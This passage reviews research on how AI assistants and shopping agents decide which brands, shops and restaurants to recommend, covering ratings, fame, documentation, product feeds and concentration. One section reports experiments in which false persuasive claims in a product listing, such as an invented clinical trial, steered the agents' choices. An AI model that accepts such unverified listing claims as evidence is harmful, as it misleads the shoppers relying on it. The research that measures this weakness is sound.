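|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The agents thus favored products the shop endorsed and were slightly less likely to choose those with paid placement. They were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers are estimated to be. Position on the page also had a large effect, which differed by model. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to one of the middle columns of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to buy it, while GPT-4.1 favored the left-hand column. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce this effect. Both views leave out position, which reflects neither the evidence about a product nor its fame.

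The equation also gives each product its own constant, which absorbs the effects of its brand, photograph and title together. The experiment shows that agents weigh evidence, but it does not measure the effect of the name.

These weights apply only to products already on the list. In a census of firms in Bali, discussed in the next section, ratings did not determine which firms got onto it. Fame also failed to get a brand onto the list when Chu and Hou added a simple search that ranked descriptions by their similarity to the user's request. The real brand ranked 8.5th out of ten on average. When the search passed only five descriptions to the model and no competitor used persuasive copy, the real brand was never among them, so the model never recommended it.

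### Distrust of unknown names or favour for famous ones

A model that always picks CeraVe over nine invented brands could be favoring a famous name or avoiding names absent from its training data. Avoiding unfamiliar names would hurt a firm founded last year but not an established firm that is less famous than the leader, while favoring famous names would hurt both.

Chu and Hou argue against general wariness because a small lead was enough for an invented brand to win, and because Anker was harder to beat than Duracell. Their first argument is weak, since a small lead would also overcome mild wariness. The second is better, but it is based on two brands in different categories.

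In their controlled experiment, Monaco and colleagues included real brands of different popularity. They gave four models 24 of their Italian shopping questions, each with five real product pages. On one of the five pages, they replaced every brand and product name with a placeholder, which they filled in different ways. An ASICS page about running shoes, for example, also appeared under the names Nike, Mizuno and Kervino, an invented brand. The other four pages stayed the same, and the team balanced the order of the pages across 38,400 rankings.

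The page's average rank was 3.21 with its true names and 3.65 with invented ones, a loss of 0.44 places (95% interval 0.23 to 0.69). The brand name accounted for 0.30 of this and the product name for 0.14. All four models ranked the page lower with invented names, with losses ranging from 0.24 places for DeepSeek to 0.57 for GPT-5.5. The loss was larger for fashion and beauty (0.68) and insurance (0.56) than for sport (0.26) and travel (0.27).

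Swapping one real brand for another made no detectable difference to rank. With the same invented product name, the page ranked 0.05 places higher under a better-known brand than under a less-known one (interval −0.11 to 0.22), although the better-known brand had, on average, about 240 times as many Google searches. The page ranked 0.19 places higher under the less-known brand than under an invented one. In the 15 questions where both real brands could appear with a real product of their own, they ranked 0.27 and 0.29 places above the invented brand and again did not differ detectably from each other.

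This suggests that when a model ranks products, recognising a name matters but extra fame adds little. But in the same team's audit of open questions, models mentioned much-searched brands more often. The two results are consistent if the degree of fame mainly affects whether a model mentions a brand at all.

These brands were "less known" only by comparison, though. They included Neutrogena, Wilson and Zurich, and at least one model had mentioned each of them in the audit. The experiment didn't include any small real firms that barely appear in models' training data, and such a firm might do no better than Kervino. The interval is also consistent with a modest advantage from fame.

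The result also complicates the tie-break view. The five pages described products with different features, so the models had evidence to compare, and the name still moved the page by almost half a place. But the team deliberately chose a page that ranked near the middle in a trial run, where the competition is likely to be close. Both this result and the medium row in Chu and Hou's table would fit the view that the name matters in close contests as well as exact ties.

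One possible flaw is that models could recognise ASICS from the text even with the names removed. When asked to guess the brand of such a page, they were right 38% of the time, but the true brand's advantage was no greater on pages they recognised more often.

### When the shop's name outweighs the product

Models also favour some websites over others when listings name the site that sells or displays the product. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had twelve models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They paired results from different websites that met the same user requirements and compared how often a model selected each one at the same position in the list. All twelve models favoured Walmart, for example, but only two favoured Target.

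To test whether the website's name caused this, the researchers took pairs of equally suitable items, one from a site the model preferred and one from a site it avoided. They swapped the site names and left the titles and descriptions unchanged. In shopping, models chose an item 19 (GPT-5.4 nano) to 65 (Llama 4 Maverick) percentage points more often when it carried the preferred site's name. The effect was smaller for hotels, at 2.5 to 24 points, and was not statistically significant for three models.

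These pairs were ties by design, so the tie-break view predicts a strong effect of the name. Another comparison by Song and colleagues fits that view less well. It covered pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one of the two. Models typically chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better item came from an avoided one, but about 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. The name seems to have outweighed a real difference in suitability, but the comparison is observational. Suitability was also rated by another model from the title and a short extract, and that model may have missed real advantages of the item it marked down.

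Models rely more on the name when product evidence is missing. Some requests set a price limit that the search results did not mention, and models then justified picking a preferred shop by saying it is usually cheap. When the researchers added the same acceptable price to both products, the preferred shop's lead shrank in all five models they tested, but the models still chose that shop between 59% and 94% of the time.

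Song and colleagues also showed that models can learn to treat a name as a sign of quality. They tuned three small models on pairs of products from two invented shops, using direct preference optimisation to reward the choice of the better product. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the pairs, the tuned models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When each shop had the better product half the time, the models chose each shop about 50% of the time.

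Both shops appeared in every training pair, so how often a name occurred cannot explain the result. The models had learned which name tended to accompany the better product. The same could happen with manufacturers, so a preference for DeWalt might come more from what people wrote about its drills than from how often they mentioned the brand. A name used this way is a kind of evidence about the product, although it may be out of date or wrong for the particular drill on offer.

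### Claims that nobody checked

If models weigh the evidence they are given, a seller can try to change that evidence. Chu and Hou tested this by pairing a real brand with an invented one that had identical specifications and adding persuasive copy to the invented brand's description. Without that copy, the invented brand won about 4% of the time. It won 73% of the time when the copy falsely claimed that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants had confirmed its effect. False claims of popularity among users raised the rate to 51%. Warnings about limited stock, flattering comparisons with more expensive products and appeals to the fear of loss raised it to only 10–13%.

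The trial claim's estimated value is 0.17 stars, the lead in rating that had the same success rate. The estimate is rough because, beyond the first step, larger leads barely raise the success rate. The 95% interval for the claim's success rate runs from 59% to 87%. The lower end corresponds to about 0.09 stars, and the upper end has no equivalent in stars because no lead in rating achieved a success rate that high.

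Models also differed in how readily they accepted claims. The trial claim won 99% of the time with Gemini, 69% with GPT-4o-mini and 55% with Claude. A grander version, with a Stanford partnership and an award, won more often with GPT-4o-mini (92.5%) but only 8.8% of the time with Claude, possibly because Claude treated it as implausible. All three models often accepted the simpler trial claim as evidence, so "weighing product evidence" means weighing what the listing states, whether or not it is true.

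Changing the style of a product page without adding facts has much less effect. Monaco and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rewrite their product pages to be better organised, more fluent or more authoritative, and rejected any version that added or removed a fact. The rewrites raised rankings by an average of 0.02 places, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Allouah and colleagues found larger gains when a model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the shopping agents, under instructions not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the agent. Three quarters of the individual tests showed no significant change, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points. The rewriting model could see the competing products and how often the agent bought each one, so it could choose which features to stress. Monaco's rewrites had to keep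 every fact on the page, so they could not be selective in this way.

A bold claim also helps a brand more when fewer sellers make it. Chu and Hou again used lists of one real and nine invented brands, and gave the trial claim to a growing number of the invented ones. With one such rival, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. It recovered to 55% with three rivals, 75% with six and 94% with all nine. Once all the invented brands made the same claim, it no longer distinguished them from one another, and the models mostly recommended the real brand again. In 1,414 trials, the models never recommended an invented brand that made no claim while others did.

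## The view that visibility follows what is written about a firm online

When an assistant searches the web before answering, many of its candidates come from the pages it finds, so a firm that few pages describe is unlikely to be one. Some researchers therefore think the deciding factor is documentation, meaning the usable information about a firm that a system can find when someone asks, such as reviews, a website, prices and mentions by others. The imaginary firm Ardmoor could make the best drill on sale and still go unnamed because no magazine has tested the drill and the firm's website lists no prices.

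Documentation and training exposure both consist largely of text about the firm, but exposure stops growing when training ends. After that, a firm can still publish its prices one day and an assistant can read them the next. If documentation determines visibility, an obscure firm should be able to gain visibility without any change to the model.

### A census of cafés and restaurants in Bali

Restaurants are a good way to test this idea because most are too small to be famous and a researcher can list the whole market before questioning an assistant. A census from August 2026 counted 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars on Google's listings in Canggu and Ubud, two areas of Bali. The team pre-registered the study by publishing its hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data.

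The team asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 96 questions, all with web search. The questions covered eight kinds of customer, such as a backpacker on a tight budget or a couple planning a romantic dinner, with six wordings for each kind in each area. Each assistant answered every question three to ten times over seven days, for a total of 2,208 answers.

Those answers contained 9,791 recommendations but only 689 different venues, so the assistants never recommended 85.6% of the market. The same number of random picks would have missed only about 13%. Among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, the assistants never recommended 72.6%. Leaving out most venues is not a fault in itself, because an adviser who always named the same few excellent cafés would leave out even more. But the assistants spread their recommendations more widely than that. The most recommended venue, a coffee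 shop in Ubud, received 1.9% of the recommendations, and the top 25 together received 28.5%.

The team compared the recommended venues with a sample of the others, 1,275 venues in all, and estimated how each factor affected a venue's chance of being recommended, with the other factors held constant. It reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. An odds ratio here is the odds of being recommended for venues with some feature divided by the odds for venues without it, so a value of 1 means no difference.

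The average venue in this sample was recommended in about 0.65% of the answers about its area. An odds ratio of 1.92, the figure for having a website, would raise that to 1.25%. For quantities such as the number of reviews, the odds ratio compares venues that differ by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread), with counts on a logarithmic scale.

The table shows the odds ratios, with 95% intervals in brackets, for being named at all and for being named first. The odds ratios for being named first cover only the 1,855 answers that recommended at least two venues from the census.

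| Factor | Named at all | Named first |
|---|---|---|
| Own website | 1.92 (1.40–2.62) | 1.33 (1.07–1.66) |
| Number of reviews | 1.64 (1.37–1.97) | 1.30 (1.18–1.44) |
| Price listed | 1.54 (1.13–2.10) | 1.32 (1.14–1.53) |
| Mentions on the web | 1.44 (1.12–1.85) | 0.92 (0.81–1.05) |
| Share of reviews that are recent | 1.41 (1.02–1.96) | 1.01 (0.89–1.14) |
| Number of review sites and blogs | 0.90 (0.80–1.02) | 1.23 (1.13–1.33) |
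| Star rating | 0.89 (0.76–1.03) | 1.17 (1.08–1.28) |
| Listing on Foursquare | 0.84 (0.63–1.13) | 0.86 (0.77–0.97) |

The first four factors have a statistically significant association with entry. Recent reviews narrowly miss significance after correction for the number of factors tested. Star rating has no detectable association with entry, and its estimate is slightly below 1. The team also expected a listing in the open directory Foursquare to help, but it did not. An early positive result disappeared when the team corrected errors in matching names.

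The assistants also recommended 14 permanently closed businesses, 93 times in total. A closed café no longer serves customers, but its reviews and its places in "best of" articles stay online. This is good evidence that a business can stay visible after it has stopped offering anything, though the recommendations could also come from the model's training data. Only one recommended venue was probably invented, and it came up ten times in more than 12,000 mentions.

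The company that funded and conducted the census sells review-management and AI-visibility tools to hospitality businesses, and the finding that reviews and an online presence bring visibility suits that business. The company published its plan in advance, froze the data before running the analysis, had a person settle disagreements about which venues an answer named, and released its code. It also reported results that did not suit it, including the one on Foursquare. The study covers only English questions about two neighbouring tourist areas.

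### Why ratings decide some studies and not others

The result for ratings does not necessarily conflict with the hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues, in which a better rating was the strongest advantage a hotel could have. That experiment tested only ranking, and ratings also mattered in Bali once a venue was among those named.

Web mentions are associated with whether a venue enters the answer but not with whether it comes first, and ratings show the opposite pattern. This fits how a search-grounded answer is produced. A venue that hardly appears on the pages the search returns drops out before the model can consider its rating. The model can then compare the remaining candidates when it writes its answer.

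A venue's chance of coming first is its chance of being named multiplied by its chance of coming first once named. Suppose a superb café with little written about it appears in 1% of answers and comes first in 40% of those, while an ordinary café with a website and thousands of reviews appears in 10% and comes first in 20% of those. The ordinary café comes first five times as often, in 2% of all answers compared with 0.4%, even though the superb café is twice as likely to come first once named.

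The effect runs in the same direction in both studies but differs in size. An odds ratio of 1.17 would raise a venue's chance of first place from 20% to about 23%, while the hotel experiment found a gain of almost 32 percentage points between 3.9 and 4.7 stars. Real venues that reach a short list may differ less in rating than the invented hotels did. An assistant reading a travel blog may also not see a rating, whereas every hotel card in the experiment displayed one.

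Selection bias may also affect the estimates for first place. A venue that made the list despite having few reviews probably had some other strength, perhaps one the team did not measure. Listed venues with few reviews may therefore differ from those with many in unmeasured strengths, which would distort the comparison.

### Whose pages the assistants cite

If online documents determine which firms an AI model recommends, much depends on who writes them. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a search-enabled version of GPT-4o with Google on requests such as "Rank the best smartphones from 1 to 10". An AI model sorted the websites that each system returned into independent media, companies' own sites and social platforms. The table shows the first two categories as shares of each system's total.

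| Market | Independent media, GPT | Independent media, Google | Company sites, GPT | Company sites, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, US | 82% | 45% | 18% | 40% |
| Cars, Canada | 69% | 41% | 31% | 37% |
| Electronics, US | 92% | 52% | 8% | 33% |
| Electronics, Canada | 78% | 54% | 22% | 23% |
| Software, US | 73% | 45% | 27% | 44% |
| Software, Canada | 74% | 32% | 26% | 54% |

GPT relied more on independent media than Google did in all six cases. Social platforms made up 11% to 23% of Google's results and almost none of GPT's. In Canadian electronics, company sites had nearly the same share in both systems, so reviews and magazines in GPT's results took the place of forums and videos rather than company sites.

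These results come from requests to rank the best products, which magazines write articles to answer. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) separated requests by purpose and found that independent media supplied 59% to 86% of the AI systems' citations when users were comparing options, while companies' own sites supplied 52% to 68% when users were ready to buy. A manufacturer's website may therefore help its chances much more when someone asks where to buy a drill than when someone asks which drill is best.

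The Bali answers also show that a firm's own pages can matter. Of the 26,993 citations in those answers, 5.3% were to one beach club's website, the most cited site, compared with 2.3% to the review site TripAdvisor.

"Third-party" is a looser term than it sounds. The first version of Żatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, reported that 85.7% of citations went to sites the brands did not own. The November revision withdraws that figure because the list of brand aliases behind it is missing and nobody can reproduce the result. Another classification, which the revision does reproduce, puts 82.4% of 131,512 citations outside websites associated with the brand. (The study's total of 167,551 citations includes two smaller datasets with different methods, so the percentage does not apply to it.)

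The remaining 82.4% does not measure press coverage either, because it includes Wikipedia, the most cited site in 11 of the 12 languages, and a large group of websites that the classifier could not place. Such figures are also sensitive to labelling errors. The original labels marked only one of Gemini's roughly 23,000 citations as a company website, because Gemini's links pass through a Google address that hides their destination. The corrected number was 1,477. Since the questions concerned particular brands, the data show which sources assistants use about a firm more than how they find the firm.

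*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Of the 149,912 citations in its dataset, 2.9% went to the website of the brand under study and 75.2% went to the websites of other businesses, including competitors and vendors in the same category. These other sites are third-party in the sense that the brand doesn't own them, but Chen and colleagues would have counted most of them as company sites. A firm like Ardmoor could get onto a list because of a rival's article about alternatives to DeWalt.

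The mix of cited sources also differs between systems and subjects. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), brand and corporate sites received 12.9% of citations, while social media and independent creators received 16.4%, far more than in GPT's answers a year earlier. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) found that government sources made up 36% of one assistant's citations for American nursing homes but only 0.3% of those for doctors. Even when an official register has good information about a doctor's quality, the assistant may not cite it.

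A page cited in an answer may not be the reason the answer names a brand. A system can generate the name DeWalt first and then find a page about it, or read a page that it never cites. Monaco and colleagues found that in 36.2% of the mentions they checked, the brand's name appeared only on third-party pages. An answer can therefore name a brand without citing its website, but the figure does not show whether the system found the page before it generated the name.

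Monaco and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing search queries. Answers based on more similar queries also named more similar brands, and similarity rose almost as steeply for brands as for cited sources (slopes of 3.57 and 4.10 for GPT). The search queries therefore seem to influence which brands get named. Part of this link may still come from the model's memory, since GPT's queries sometimes already contain brand names.

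### Documents, or the success behind them

Successful firms accumulate documents online, but assistants may recommend them for other reasons connected with their success. A restaurant that has been full for ten years, for example, has thousands of reviews, a maintained website and a place in the travel guides. The census controlled for the number of reviews and web mentions when it estimated the effect of a website, which removes some of the influence of size. It did not measure a venue's age, turnover or professional management, which could account for part of the 1.92, and the team treats the figure as an association.

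Controlling for the number of reviews also makes the result on ratings harder to interpret. Good food brings in customers, customers write reviews, and reviews help a restaurant appear in the answers. Comparing restaurants with equal numbers of reviews leaves out this indirect effect of quality. The analysis found no detectable effect of higher ratings among restaurants with the same amount of documentation, but better restaurants could still be more visible overall.

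The number of reviews also measures fame. A café with 5,000 reviews is widely known, and its name probably appears more often in training text. If reviews helped only because a model could find them by searching, their advantage should disappear when the model cannot search. Ibrahim and Zaki found that recommended restaurants had three to five times as many reviews as the typical one, a range that includes answers from memory alone. Having a website or a listed price is a less obvious sign of fame, so the association of each with being recommended supports the documentation view better than the larger body of evidence on reviews does.

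A comparison by Monaco and colleagues raises a similar doubt about brands. The least searched-for fifth of brands received under 1% of mentions, and the most searched-for fifth received 1.2% to 5.3%, depending on the system. The curves relating a brand's search popularity to its mentions overlapped whether the systems' web search was on or off. If current documents determined which brands were mentioned, and did so independently of fame, turning on web search should have changed that relationship. The result is less damaging to this view if famous brands are also the best documented, since web search would then favour much the same brands as the systems' training does. But in that case the audit can't show whether mentions follow fame or online coverage, because both would produce the same result.

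A model's memory of a brand can also affect how it uses the documents it finds. In controlled experiments, *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that brand names change ChatGPT's ranking of sources in line with the model's existing associations with those brands. Being written about online may therefore be necessary for a small firm to become visible, but not sufficient.

A trial could separate these explanations. Researchers could find several hundred Balinese cafés that have no website and list no prices, choose half at random, and publish a simple site and a menu for each. They would then ask the assistants the same questions for some months. Random selection would make the two groups similar in food, age and fame, so a lasting difference in visibility would be the effect of the new sites and menus. The census team calls such interventions the natural next step.

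### The switch to shop feeds in ChatGPT

In July 2026, ChatGPT's shopping mode changed where it gets its products, which was a little like that trial. Profound's *ChatGPT 5.6 has transformed Shopping mode* (2026) tracked about 1.75 million shopping prompts. On July 10, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the share of product retrievals from shop feeds rather than web search rose from 8.26% to 61.54%. Around the same date, 450 of Profound's customers lost at least a third of their visibility in shopping answers, and 67 gained at least a third.

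Product quality, sales and fame do not change that much overnight for hundreds of firms, so the episode is stronger evidence than a correlation between reviews and recommendations. The system switched from relying mainly on one body of documents to relying on another, and different sellers became visible.

The experiment is still imperfect because the new source arrived together with a new model, which may have changed the recommendations by itself. Profound chose customers with large swings from the thousands it tracks, so the numbers do not show what happened to a typical seller. Many of these customers are shops, and a shop can lose visibility because ChatGPT sends buyers to another shop for the same product. Profound also sells visibility tracking, so it has a reason to make the change look urgent.

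Profound's figures also don't fully agree with each other. In an earlier analysis, it reported that the share of feeds had risen from 4.3% in late November 2025 to about 20%, well above the 8.26% it later gave for just before the switch. Profound may have counted different things in the two analyses. Both show growth, but the size of the jump is uncertain.

Profound concludes that a brand that has not joined the feed system is ineligible for 65% of ChatGPT's shopping recommendations. That is too strong for manufacturers, because if The Home Depot sends its catalogue to OpenAI, the drills in it can reach ChatGPT even if their makers have sent nothing. A small firm that sells only from its own website is in a weaker position because no retailer lists its products. However, shops on Shopify join automatically, and Shopify accounts for about 35% of feed retrievals.

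Product feeds make a seller's visibility depend partly on a commercial arrangement, either with OpenAI or with a retailer that OpenAI has accepted. Anyone can publish a web page, but only approved partners can currently send OpenAI a feed of their own, according to *Agentic Commerce*, OpenAI's documentation for merchants.

OpenAI uses a separate set of rules to choose which shops to show for a given product. It says that it ranks merchants by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether they make the product or are its main seller. In its merchant documentation, OpenAI adds that optional feed data, including reviews and "performance signals", improve a product's ranking, but it does not define those signals there. If they include sales figures, feeds could tie recommendations more closely to what people buy than web pages do.

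## The view that recommendations match neither sales nor fame

Some researchers doubt that any single measure of a firm's size or fame can explain which brands AI models recommend. They point mostly to cases where a model leaves out a household name or favours a firm over a rival ten times its size. They think a brand's place in a list depends largely on how well it fits the particular question, and only loosely on its size.

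### Well-known brands that no model named

Malthouse and colleagues' drill lists came from a larger test that also covered hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and cruises. With web search off, they sent each request 40 times to each of the six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which gave 240 lists per category. They compiled the list of competitors mainly from BrandZ, a brand survey by the research firm Kantar, and from market-share figures, so they could also see which brands were missing from the models' lists.

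The hiking jacket lists never included L.L.Bean, Eddie Bauer or REI Co-op, the drill lists never included Craftsman or Black+Decker, and the coffee maker lists never included Braun or Philips. However, each list had room for only five brands, and the same five filled every drill list, so Craftsman could have been a close sixth or far behind.

BrandZ also scores brand salience, which had little systematic relation to how prominently the models listed a brand. The clearest link was in cruises, where Carnival (177) and Royal Caribbean (162) had the highest salience and ranked near the top. But the models almost never named Disney (111), and they listed Viking (70) prominently. For drills and jackets, they seemed to favor expensive brands, such as Milwaukee and Arc'teryx, over mass-market ones, but this pattern did not hold in every other category.

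The finding on salience is weaker than it sounds because the team judged the relation from charts and published no correlation for it. BrandZ mostly covers leading brands, so the charts can't show whether salience separates those brands from obscure ones. The drill survey also dates from 2022.

Google search interest was the best predictor of a brand's mean reciprocal rank. The correlation across 82 brands was 0.63, after the team transformed both measures to limit the influence of extreme values. Squaring 0.63 gives 0.40, so search interest leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained. In a regression on all five measures of attention, search interest had the largest weight, followed by online conversation. Advertising, press mentions and Wikipedia views added little.

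The study does not test whether recommendations follow sales. It used market-share figures only to help choose the competitors, and some of those figures are old. The drill figures are from 2017, and the cat food and cruise figures are from 2019.

### How the question brings back a missing brand

Malthouse and colleagues then tried requests that described a buyer, such as a hobbyist who learns from YouTube videos and builds things at weekends, or a teacher who needs a tough, affordable jacket for school trips. None of the requests named Craftsman or L.L.Bean. The table shows how often each brand appeared.

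| Request | Craftsman | L.L.Bean |
|---|---|---|
| Product type only | 0% | 0% |
| Buyer's needs | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| Language from the brand's own marketing | 81.3% | 88.5% |

Craftsman's mean reciprocal rank for the needs-based requests was 0.108. Dividing that by its inclusion rate gives 0.31, so it typically came around third when it appeared. L.L.Bean appeared in only about 13 of 240 lists, so describing a suitable customer did little to get it recommended.

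The requests in the last row are unrealistic, because few shoppers use a brand's marketing language. But they show that the models' memory contained both brands and linked them with the right kind of product, so missing information can't explain the zeros. The result better fits the narrower version of the training-exposure view, in which a name has to be common near the words of the question, not just common overall.

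The 35.4% may be too high for ordinary requests. The paper's methods section describes the needs-based requests as part of a general set of 100, but its limitations section describes them as written specifically for the two brands. If the team had Craftsman in mind when writing them, a real hobbyist might see the brand less often.

### Measuring concentration with the Gini coefficient

Even if larger firms receive more recommendations, their advantage may be smaller or larger than their advantage in sales. Researchers often measure such inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every firm has the same amount and approaches 1 when one firm among many has everything. To calculate it for n firms, sort their amounts from smallest (x₁) to largest (xₙ) and compute:

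G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

Suppose four drill makers have revenues of $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $14 million. With four firms, the multipliers are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the numerator is −3 − 2 + 3 + 42 = 40. The denominator is 4 × 20 = 80, so the Gini coefficient is 40/80 = 0.50.

Suppose an assistant names the same firms in 30%, 40%, 50% and 80% of its answers. The numerator is −0.9 − 0.4 + 0.5 + 2.4 = 1.6 and the denominator is 4 × 2.0 = 8, so the Gini coefficient is 0.20. The firms are in the same order by mentions as by revenue, so the rank correlation is 1, but mentions are spread much more evenly than revenue. The largest firm has 70% of the revenue and only 40% of the mentions.

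### Fifty brands in five industries

Żatuchin found this pattern when he compared 50 brands, ten in each of five industries. He averaged each brand's inclusion rate over the 50 questions about its industry and compared that average with the brand's annual revenue, or the closest published figure. The table gives the February 2026 results from the corrected version of the study, with 95% intervals for the rank correlations.

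| Industry | Gini, recommendations | Gini, revenue | Rank correlation | Most recommended | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.42 (−0.36 to 0.94) | Deloitte | Deloitte |
| E-commerce | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.55 (−0.33 to 1.00) | Amazon | Amazon |
| Financial technology | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.86 (0.39 to 1.00) | Stripe | PayPal |
| Health technology | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.47 (−0.32 to 0.84) | Epic Systems | GE HealthCare |
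| Software | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.79 (0.21 to 1.00) | HubSpot | Salesforce |

Recommendations were less concentrated than revenue in every industry, with a mean Gini coefficient of 0.30. They were still related to size, with a correlation of 0.635 when Żatuchin pooled the 47 brands with a revenue figure and 0.616 when he repeated the study in September. Within a single industry, ten brands are too few for a precise estimate, and three of the five intervals include zero.

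The gap between sales and recommendations is largest in software. Salesforce had about 13 times HubSpot's revenue ($41.5 billion versus $3.1 billion), but it appeared in 33.7% of answers, compared with 39.5% for HubSpot. The intervals for those two rates overlap, so HubSpot's lead is uncertain, but it is much clearer that Salesforce did not appear anywhere near 13 times as often.

Żatuchin suggests, but did not test, that tuning may flatten the distribution, because people who rate answers during training tend to prefer several plausible options to one. Part of the gap also comes from how he measured size and chose the brands. A company's revenue covers everything it sells, in every country, so it is not a market share. The software group includes Salesforce alongside Miro, which makes online whiteboards, and Ahrefs, which makes search marketing tools, so Salesforce's size is no reason to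 recommend it to someone who wants a whiteboard.

Inclusion rates on individual questions were much more extreme than the averages, which make all the brands look moderately visible. Of the 2,500 brand-question pairs, 1,433 had an inclusion rate of zero and 472 had a rate of at least 80%. HubSpot, for example, reached 80% on 17 of the 50 software questions and never appeared in the answers to 25 others.

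*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports the same effect in another audit. Depending on the model, the Gini coefficient was 0.20 to 0.31 for total mentions, but 0.62 to 0.69 for a measure that weighted each question's distribution of mentions equally. The result also depends on what researchers count. Schulte and colleagues found a mean Gini coefficient of 0.715 for the websites that AI search engines cite.

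Answers to some questions named specialists outside Żatuchin's sample of 50 brands instead of the large firms in it. Follow Up Boss appeared in every answer about customer-management software for estate agents, and Doxy.me in every answer about offering video appointments to patients. A small firm can therefore dominate the answers to a narrow question even if it never appears in answers to a broader one.

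### How a short list shrinks giants and omits small firms

A list names each brand at most once, however large the brand is. If every answer names five brands, no brand can receive more than a fifth of the mentions. For example, if an assistant always names the five largest of twenty drill makers, each of those five receives a fifth of the mentions, regardless of its market share.

| Firms | Share of sales, each | Share of mentions, each |
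|---|---|---|
| Largest firm | 40% | 20% |
| Next four | 10% | 20% |
| Other fifteen | 1.3% | 0% |

The largest firm's share of mentions is half its share of sales, the next four firms' shares of mentions are twice their shares of sales, and the other fifteen firms get no mentions. Among the top five, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.30 for sales to 0 for mentions. Across all twenty, it rises from 0.61 to 0.75. The assistant therefore appears to make the market more equal if a researcher studies only the top five firms, but less equal if the researcher studies all twenty.

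Żatuchin chose mostly revenue leaders and some regional challengers, so his results are closer to the first case. The Bali census covered a whole market. No venue dominated the recommendations there, but the assistants left out most venues.

The limit on repetition explains only part of the gap in software. Żatuchin's figures imply that an average answer named about 2.2 of the ten software brands. At that rate, if every answer had named Salesforce, it would have received about 45% of the mentions, well below its 85% share of the group's revenue. It actually received about 15%. Differences between the questions, the models' tuning or some other preference must account for the rest.

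### Market share in insurance

American insurance allows a more direct comparison with sales, because regulators publish each company's share of premiums. *AI chatbots don't recommend insurers in proportion to their market share* (Recamara, 2026) describes a benchmark by Brainpan.AI, a firm that measures AI visibility. The firm put 300 shopping questions to five assistants and counted 4,328 mentions in the 1,500 answers. In home insurance, Amica's share of AI visibility was 10.8 times its market share.

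Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Search Changes Insurance Marketing* gives the underlying figures, 7.6% against about 0.7%. It also reports the opposite gap for Farmers, which had 3.6% of the car insurance market but 0.05% of the visibility.

The answers named about three brands each, so Amica, with 7.6% of the mentions, would appear in roughly one answer in four or five. Any small insurer named that often will have a share of mentions many times its share of premiums, which makes Amica's ratio less surprising than it looks. The figure shows that assistants include Amica in lists that presumably leave out most firms of its size.

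The 0.05% figure for Farmers is fragile. If visibility means a share of mentions, it would be about two mentions even out of the full 4,328. *The Auto Insurance AI Visibility Index 2026*, from the public relations agency 5WPR, gives a very different result. It covers 184 answers to 24 questions about car insurance, all from one day in September. Farmers appeared in 18.5% of the answers, which works out at about 3% of the mentions of the thirteen most-named insurers, close to its market share. The two benchmarks agree better on Amica, a small company that does well in both. It appeared in 41.8% of the 5WPR answers, ahead of Allstate at 37%.

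The Hartford's standing also depends on the measure. It was among the top three names in 88.1% of the answers that mentioned it, but Recamara reports that only 27.6% of the insurer's appearances included an active recommendation. Both benchmarks come from firms with an interest in AI visibility, and neither measures the quality of the insurance.

### Language models and conventional recommenders

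Online shops and streaming services used automated recommendations long before chatbots. Their systems tend to favor items that are already popular, because they learn from purchases, clicks or ratings, and popular items supply most of that data. Researchers expected language models to favor popular items at least as much.

In *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024) found less bias than expected. The three Amazon researchers used a public collection of 10 million film ratings. They gave models a user's viewing history and asked for ten more films, then compared the recommendations with those of conventional systems that rely on similar users or similar films.

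They measured a film's popularity by its number of ratings. Their bias score is the average logarithm of that number for the recommended films, minus the same average for the films the user had watched. A score of 0 means the recommended films are as popular as the ones the user had watched. The middle column of the table converts the scores into ratios. The hit rate reflects how often the ten recommendations included films that the user had rated but the researchers had held back.

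| Recommender | Bias score | Popularity relative to the user's films | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular films | 1.455 | 4.3 times | 1.4% |
| Similar films | 0.957 | 2.6 times | 28.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.682 | 2.0 times | 6.7% |
| Similar users | 0.630 | 1.9 times | 41.1% |
| GPT-4 | 0.392 | 1.5 times | 8.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.377 | 1.5 times | 5.4% |
| Random films | −4.020 | 0.02 times | 0.1% |

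GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 still recommended films more popular than those in the user's history, but by a smaller margin than the conventional systems did. They were also far less accurate, though the conventional systems had data on all users' ratings while the language models had only one person's history. A low bias score therefore does not mean that the recommendations are good, as the random recommender shows.

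The test is weak evidence of how models answer a request for a cordless drill, which comes with no history to match. The models tested are also several generations old. Later research is mixed. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that untuned language models often show weaker popularity bias than conventional systems but can also amplify it. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) found that popularity bias persists.

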